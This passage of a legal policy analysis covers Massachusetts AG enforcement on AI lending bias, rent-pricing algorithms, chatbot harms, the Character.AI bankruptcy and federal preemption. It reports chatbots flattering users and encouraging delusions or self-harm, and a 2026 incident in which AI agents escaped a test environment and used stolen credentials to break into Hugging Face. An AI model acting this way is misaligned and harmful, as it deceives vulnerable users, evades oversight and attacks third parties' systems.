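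The AGO also did not use Chapter 151B, the basis for the advisory's warning about algorithmic discrimination, relying instead on Chapter 93A and ECOA. A chart by the state's anti-discrimination commission, MCAD (2013), suggests a possible explanation. It lists race and national origin among the characteristics that Chapter 151B protects in mortgage lending, but not among those it protects in credit generally, which include sex, age and marital status. If this limit still applies, the statute would not have covered the AGO's central claims about student loans. In *Credit and financial services civil rights protections*, the AGO nevertheless tells the public that Chapter 151B prohibits discrimination in credit, without mentioning the limit.

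### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The AGO's reliance on ECOA has become riskier since the settlement. In April 2025, less than three months before the settlement, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate impact. Soon after the settlement, *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presented the Earnest case as a sign that the theory would survive in the states.

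Regulation B had long recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, proposed to remove the test. Twenty-one attorneys general objected, according to Orrick's *Attorneys general pen letter against CFPB’s amendments to Regulation B* (2025). According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, 2026. The agency holds that the Act bans only intentional discrimination.

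Two lawsuits challenge the change. Two nonprofits, a statistical consultancy and a software company filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties have until January 12, 2027 to finish their written arguments. The article predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB, because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026.

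The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Section 3.16* links ECOA to Chapter 93A, but the AGO cannot use that link if a practice does not violate ECOA. A lender sued today over a variable like the Cohort Default Rate would point to the new Regulation B, and ECOA protects lenders that follow the CFPB's rules in good faith. The AGO could reply that the CFPB has misread the statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* described it as unclear whether courts would accept the agency's reading.

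The AGO also alleged that using the default rate was unfair and deceptive under Chapter 93A. That claim does not depend on ECOA, and section 3.16 separately forbids practices that are "oppressive or otherwise unconscionable". A lender could respond by citing Judge Kelley's dismissal of the Chapter 93A claim against SafeRent, but that ruling would not bind a state court.

The claim about inaccurate refusal notices is much safer because the duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA itself. The CFPB's amendments concern disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. For mortgages, the AGO can also use Chapter 151B, which covers race directly. The federal change therefore weakens the AGO most in student, car and personal lending.

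A state could respond with its own rule, as New Jersey has done. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block that rule in September 2026, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A similar Massachusetts regulation would probably face the same objection.

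Earnest's specific promises remain in force whatever happens to Regulation B. It still may not use the default rate or school rank unless a signed amendment or a court order changes that. Its duty to conduct "fair lending testing" is less certain, because the AGO never defined the phrase to include disparate impact. Earnest could argue that it now needs to test only for intentional discrimination under federal law. The AGO could answer that the assurance also covers state law and that it had faulted Earnest specifically for not testing for disparate impact.

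### The RealPage rent-pricing case

The AGO has also challenged pricing algorithms under antitrust law. In January 2025, Massachusetts joined the US Justice Department and nine other states in a case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, and six large landlords.

The states allege that landlords gave RealPage confidential rent data, knowing that its software would use the data to recommend prices to their competitors as well. Suppose two landlords on the same street have empty apartments. Each would normally consider cutting the rent before the other did. If both follow recommendations based on each other's private data, neither may need to cut it. The alleged harm does not depend on any error or bias in the software.

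Two landlords have each settled with the states for $7 million, Greystar in November 2025 and LivCor in June 2026. LivCor had used the software in two Massachusetts buildings with about 1,541 apartments, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Secures $7 Million Multistate Settlement With Property Management Company Livcor*, 2026). The state government was to receive $649,842, equivalent to roughly $420 per apartment.

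LivCor agreed, subject to a federal court's approval, not to use software that relies on competitors' private data to recommend rents. If it uses another company's pricing algorithm without the certification the settlement requires, it must accept a court-appointed monitor. It must also cooperate in the states' case against RealPage and the landlords Camden, Pinnacle and Willow Bridge. That case was still under way when the AGO announced the settlement on June 18, 2026.

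## Joint action with other states on chatbots and federal AI law

RealPage is a joint lawsuit, but most of the AGO's work with other states on AI has been through letters, which each attorney general decides separately whether to sign. Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* reports that attorneys general from both parties wrote to companies and Congress that year about gaps in AI regulation, and that some began enforcing their own states' laws against AI companies. In November 2025, the Attorney General Alliance, an association of attorney general offices, announced a bipartisan AI task force.

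### What joint action can compel

A letter is not legally binding, but a company that had received a detailed warning would struggle to plead ignorance if the AGO later sought civil penalties under Chapter 93A.

Attorneys general can force a company to hand over evidence in an investigation. There is no multistate subpoena, so each office uses its own powers, such as the civil investigative demand in Massachusetts. Chapter 93A's confidentiality rule complicates sharing evidence with other states, but a company may well consent to it, since answering one set of questions is less work than answering forty.

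The states need a settlement or a court order to stop a practice or make a company pay. In a lawsuit, they can ask for injunctions and penalties. In a bankruptcy, they can file a notice to inform the judge of their concerns and reserve their right to object, or an objection to ask the judge to reject or change the company's proposal.

### The 2025 letters to chatbot companies

In August 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published a letter from 44 attorneys general, including Campbell, to 13 AI companies. It followed the disclosure of internal Meta documents approving chatbots that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". The attorneys general told the companies not to hurt children and promised to hold them accountable if they knowingly did, but asked for no particular safeguard. Their main legal point was that companies that benefit from children's use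 of their products owe duties to those children as consumers.

The same 13 companies received a much more detailed letter dated December 9, 2025. Campbell co-led the letter with the attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and West Virginia, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). Two of the four were Democrats and two were Republicans.

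The full text, which the Iowa Attorney General (2025) posted, concerns two kinds of chatbot output. In "sycophantic" outputs, the chatbot seeks the user's approval, for instance by flattering them or validating their doubts and anger. "Delusional" outputs are false or likely to mislead, including those in which a chatbot presents itself as human. Read literally, the second definition covers any factual error, such as a wrong date for a battle.

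The attorneys general linked such outputs to the suicides of two teenagers, aged 14 and 16, and to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They also cited other deaths, poisonings, domestic violence and hospitalisations for psychosis. They wrote that in several cases chatbots had encouraged users' delusions or assured users that they were not delusional. They blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model toward answers that people rate highly. If people rate answers that agree with them more highly, the model learns to agree with users.

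Most of this evidence came from news reports and lawsuits, and no court had found that a chatbot caused the deaths. The letter's examples involving children relied heavily on a report by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, whose adult researchers had posed as children in chats with Character.AI bots. Such tests can show what a product will say to a child's account, but not how often real children have these conversations or what happens to them afterward.

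The attorneys general warned that the companies might be violating laws on unfair and deceptive practices, defective products, failure to warn and children's privacy. They also raised criminal law, citing *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), in which Massachusetts's highest court upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. The decision confirmed that words can support a homicide conviction in the state. But prosecutors had to prove that the woman acted recklessly, and in a chatbot case they would have to prove something similar about the company or its staff, since a chatbot cannot be a defendant.

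The attorneys general asked for 16 safeguards, including these:

- Companies should test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release and publish the results.
- They should recall a product if they cannot stop dangerous outputs.
- They should keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where people type, and notify users who may have seen harmful outputs.
- They should let outside auditors examine their models and let academics publish findings without the company's approval.
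- They should separate safety decisions from revenue goals and make named executives responsible for safety.
- They should prevent outputs that encourage child users toward self-harm, drug use, violence or secrecy from their parents, and adjust conversations to the user's age.

Some of these would be easy to carry out. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw a model quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made ChatGPT too flattering. But once a developer has released a model for public download, it cannot get the copies back. The attorneys general did not define how much testing is "reasonable and appropriate", a gap the AGO also left in its 2024 advisory.

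They asked the companies to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026, and to email their replies to officials in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In the letter, they did not ask the companies to make those replies public. A company that agreed to all the changes would not have bound itself as Earnest did, because Earnest signed an agreement that the AGO can enforce in court.

Massachusetts has not joined every such effort. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children at users' request. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026) does not list Massachusetts as a signatory.

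### From letters to lawsuits

Kentucky's attorney general, who had signed the December letter, sued the company behind Character.AI before the January deadline. The lawsuit, filed on January 8, 2026, alleged that the company led children to harm themselves. It was the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

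Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. Five of those eight states had signed the December letter. Massachusetts, which had helped lead the letter, was not among the eight. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states used the same outside lawyers and long identical passages but filed in their own courts. This lets each state rely on its own statute and a local judge, but nine courts, counting Florida's, could reach different conclusions about the same product.

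The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, and they accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built protections suited to users' ages.

The AGO could bring the safety claim under Chapter 93A without new legislation, because its advisory treats untested assurances about an AI system as deceptive. The office would have to identify the assurances and show that they were misleading. A deception claim does not require proof that a conversation caused a particular death, which would be much harder to establish.

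The AGO's April 2026 victory over Meta on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, would also help in a case against a chatbot company. Meta could point out that users wrote the posts on Instagram, whereas a chatbot company's own model generates the replies. Character.AI could argue that users design many of its characters, but those users do not write the characters' replies.

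Free speech may be a better defence. In May 2025 the federal judge hearing a mother's suit against Character.AI declined to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question in that case.

In August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over claims that its platforms are addictive and harm children. In *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, Whitford and Miller (2026) expected the states to turn to chatbots next. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called the concerns comparable.

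### The Character.AI bankruptcy

The AGO's most extensive action on chatbots concerns Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Massachusetts and several other states then opened investigations, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

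The states' investigation of Character.AI found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026, before the states had resolved the matter, and proposed to sell its assets.

On October 14, Campbell and 39 other attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. They asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale and reserved the right to challenge a sale. The company had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on the platform, but a buyer could reverse those restrictions. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the company's draft contract for bidders left out all nine conditions the states had set.

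Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that Character.AI was selling users' chats, including ones about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, along with their profiles, their IP addresses and the risk scores it had given to people it flagged. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, about one in ten of them registered to minors. The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

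Such promises matter in bankruptcy. If a company's policy prohibits transferring personal information to outsiders, it generally cannot sell that information in violation of the policy unless a consumer privacy ombudsman has had a chance to review the sale and the judge approves it after a hearing. The judge must also find that nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. A state with a good argument under its consumer protection statute can therefore try to block the sale in advance rather than seek a penalty afterward, which might be worth little against a bankrupt company. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at the states' urging.

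In November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware one day earlier, as the opening bidder for the platform, with an offer of $10 million. Forty-two attorneys general objected, arguing that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and that it could resell the chats. They asked the judge to reject the bidder and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) does not list Massachusetts among the objectors, although the state had joined the October notice.

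The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder after the company disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing it. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The states had objected to that deal too. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will receive the accounts and chat histories of adult users but not those of users under 18. Character.ai says it is not selling data to a data buyer, since Smirks and Pangs intends to keep the platform running. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, 2026.

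Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, though the company has not said whether it did so because of their objections. The exclusion depends on the company knowing who is a minor. A 14-year-old who entered a false birth date may still have an adult account, and those chats would go to the buyer.

The buyer is also getting the company's AI models, and the company has disclosed that it trains them on people's conversations. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The objecting states had asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale. They cited earlier cases in which the FTC made companies destroy such models, including one in 2022 over a weight-loss app for children. The company did not mention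 such an exclusion in its announcement. Destroying the models could leave the buyer with little to operate, so a judge trying to raise money for creditors would have a strong reason to look for a milder condition.

### The dispute over federal preemption

The states' freedom to bring such cases depends partly on Congress. In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI regulations. A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general, including Campbell, objected that the ban would remove state protections without creating federal ones. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

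The House text made an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable products. Chapter 93A might therefore have survived in many cases, while laws written specifically for AI would have been much more likely to be blocked. The AGO's advisory, written a year before the proposal, did not mention this advantage of its approach.

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 through the annual defence bill and failed. On December 11, two days after the chatbot letter, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would still have to persuade a judge that federal law or the Constitution overrode it.

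Trump's order also called for a proposal to Congress that would leave state child-safety laws in place, so the chatbot letters are fairly safe politically. The advisory's warnings about bias are less safe, because the order criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results.

Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, linked the two disputes that week, saying in *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) that he expected his colleagues to defend the states' right to fill an "inexcusable federal vacuum".

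In September 2026, Massachusetts joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general who asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. They cited a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their own agents had also taken dangerous and unlawful actions online. The attorneys general blamed training that rewards a model for reaching its goal, which can lead it to act recklessly.

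They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led incident responses with public findings, and safety leaders free from pressure to maximise profit. They also wanted international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence. They asked Congress not to preempt state laws and to let state officials enforce federal ones, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). These requests go well beyond the AGO's 2024 advisory, which concerned buyers, borrowers and tenants. Consumer protection law offers little help when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers but nobody has misled a customer.

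### One national standard or many

A developer usually builds one model and offers it across the country. If each state required its own tests, the strictest state would in effect set the rules for everyone, and voters elsewhere would have no say. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, said that inconsistent rules do not make people safer and only cause confusion.

Fowler was criticising a Massachusetts proposal. In July 2026 the state Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent reviews of the most advanced models at least every 120 days (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Reviewers would assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. They would publish their findings, but the state could not use them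 to halt development. In August the provisions still needed agreement from the House and Governor Healey, who had not included them in her own version of the bill.

Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country, but OpenAI argued that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. OpenAI wanted states to copy Illinois, which requires an annual audit of whether a company follows its own safety rules. Fowler compared that audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart.

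The argument for uniformity is strongest for rules like these, because repeated reviews take time and money, and states could require different reviews. It is much weaker for Chapter 93A, because a company can comply with fifty bans on deceptive advertising by making the same truthful claims everywhere, as companies that sell other products already do.

Congress could accept both points by setting one national testing regime and leaving general consumer protection laws alone. The 26 attorneys general went further and opposed any preemption. Their position is easy to understand after the CFPB's reversal on disparate impact, which showed how quickly a federal agency can withdraw a protection that states have relied on.

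Published reviews could also help the AGO enforce existing law. If a reviewer found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon while its developer was advertising it as safe, the AGO could bring an ordinary deception claim based on the contradiction.
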